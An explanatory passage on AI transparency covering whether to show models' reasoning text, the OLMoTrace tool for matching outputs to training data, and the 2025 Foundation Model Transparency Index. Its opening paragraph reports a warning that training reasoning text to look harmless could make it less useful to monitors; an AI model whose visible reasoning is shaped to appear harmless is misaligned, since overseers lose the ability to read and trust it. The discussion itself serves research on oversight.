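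Hiding the reasoning text may also have a benefit. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can see the text, developers will come under pressure to make it look harmless, for legal or reputational reasons. Training for that could make the text less useful to monitors, so the researchers make no recommendation about showing it. When the text is hidden, however, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what it contains.

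Open training data lets researchers investigate where an answer came from. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. It covers trillions of tokens and returns results within seconds. If an OLMo model wrote "677 is a prime number because it has no divisors other than 1 and itself", a researcher could check whether any training document contained the same words.

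A match would show that the model had seen the sentence, though it could still have worked out the answer independently. The lack of a match would be even harder to interpret, because a model could learn that 677 is prime from a list that runs "673, 677, 683", which contains no phrase from the output. If the model answered only "Yes", there would be nothing distinctive to search for.

Few developers come close to this level of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project web page, 2025). The scores also describe models that are now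 old, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

The index measures what companies disclose, which can differ from the access outsiders have to the models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports about themselves and that the researchers prepared the other six. Those six included DeepSeek and Alibaba, though anyone can download their scored models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, for free. OpenAI submitted a report on o3, but nobody outside the company can record the model's attention weights.
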